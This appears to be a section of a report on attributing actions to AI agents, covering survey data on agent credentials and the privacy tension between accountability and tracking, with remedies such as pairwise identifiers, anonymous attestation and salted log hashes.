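Surveys suggest that attribution is a common problem. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 68% of whom said their organisation couldn't clearly distinguish the two. Respondents could give several answers about how agents identify themselves:

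- 52% use workload identities;
- 43% use shared service accounts;
- 36% give an agent its own identity, as Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds;
- 31% let agents act under a person's identity.

Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The survey's 43% is close to the 45.6% for shared API keys that Otsuka and colleagues cite, but their figure for agents with independent identities was only 21.9%, so the true number is uncertain.

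Other surveys have similar sponsors. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity vendor Strata, 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and only 18% were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents. The Cloud Security Alliance also reports that only 21% kept a real-time inventory of their agents. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed more than 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* and found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were or what those agents could access.

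These figures don't show how many companies keep agents' keys in hardware. A company that can't list its agents should inventory them and give each one separate credentials before enrolling them in TPMs.

### The dispute over privacy

An identity that reliably connects an action to agent A also makes it easier to track the person A works for. Kontsevoy, writing in TechRadar, wants companies to "eliminate anonymity entirely" from their infrastructure, partly to make attackers easier to catch. Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, worries that services could connect the activities of a person's various agents. She imagines someone asking an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That request would reveal far more about the person than a list of the airline websites they visited.

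Kontsevoy and Flanagan mostly discuss different settings. Kontsevoy is concerned with a company's own systems, where an engineer who changes production has little claim to anonymity, and Flanagan with individuals who use many outside services. Their views conflict when the same identity is used in both settings. For example, the laptop serial number in Steele's log entries helps an investigator inside the company, but two outside services that received it could tell they were dealing with the same laptop.

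Flanagan also points out that a service can check an agent's authority without necessarily learning who granted it. One way to do this is with pairwise identifiers, which give each service a different name for the same person. The company can compute them with a keyed hash, which nobody can reproduce without the secret $k$:

$$\text{ID} = \mathrm{HMAC}(k,\ \text{person},\ \text{service})$$

A clinic and an airline can't match these identifiers with each other, but the company can look up either one after an incident. Ganesan's design already uses a separate key for each service. However, a mandate can list several services, and if B signs one that covers both the clinic and the airline, each may learn about the other. Network addresses and timing can also identify B.

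Attestation can undo the benefit of pairwise identifiers, because the evidence may identify the chip. Chrome avoids this by sending websites a new public key for each session and no attestation, so the websites must trust that the key is in hardware. Ganesan would send services only the assurance level, which he considers a partial remedy, and leaves anonymous attestation for future work.

In a scheme called Direct Anonymous Attestation, a TPM proves that it is one of a group of genuine chips without revealing which one. It can also use a different stable pseudonym for each service, so that a service can recognise a returning chip but different services can't use the pseudonyms to link their records of it.

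Logs may also reveal what B asked for. Storing a hash of the request hides its text unless the text is easy to guess. If a form has only 10,000 possible answers, anyone can hash them all in well under a second and see which one matches. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this if the company keeps the number private, but the company also needs to be able to produce it in a dispute. *Notarized Agents* encrypts each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, though the log probably still shows which service issued the receipt and when.

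With any of these remedies, someone must still be able to connect a pseudonym to `build-12` and to B after an incident. The company that runs A should usually keep this mapping, because it already knows both. If a customer might accuse that company of lying, an independent party should also hold an encrypted copy of the mapping and open it only for a specific dispute.
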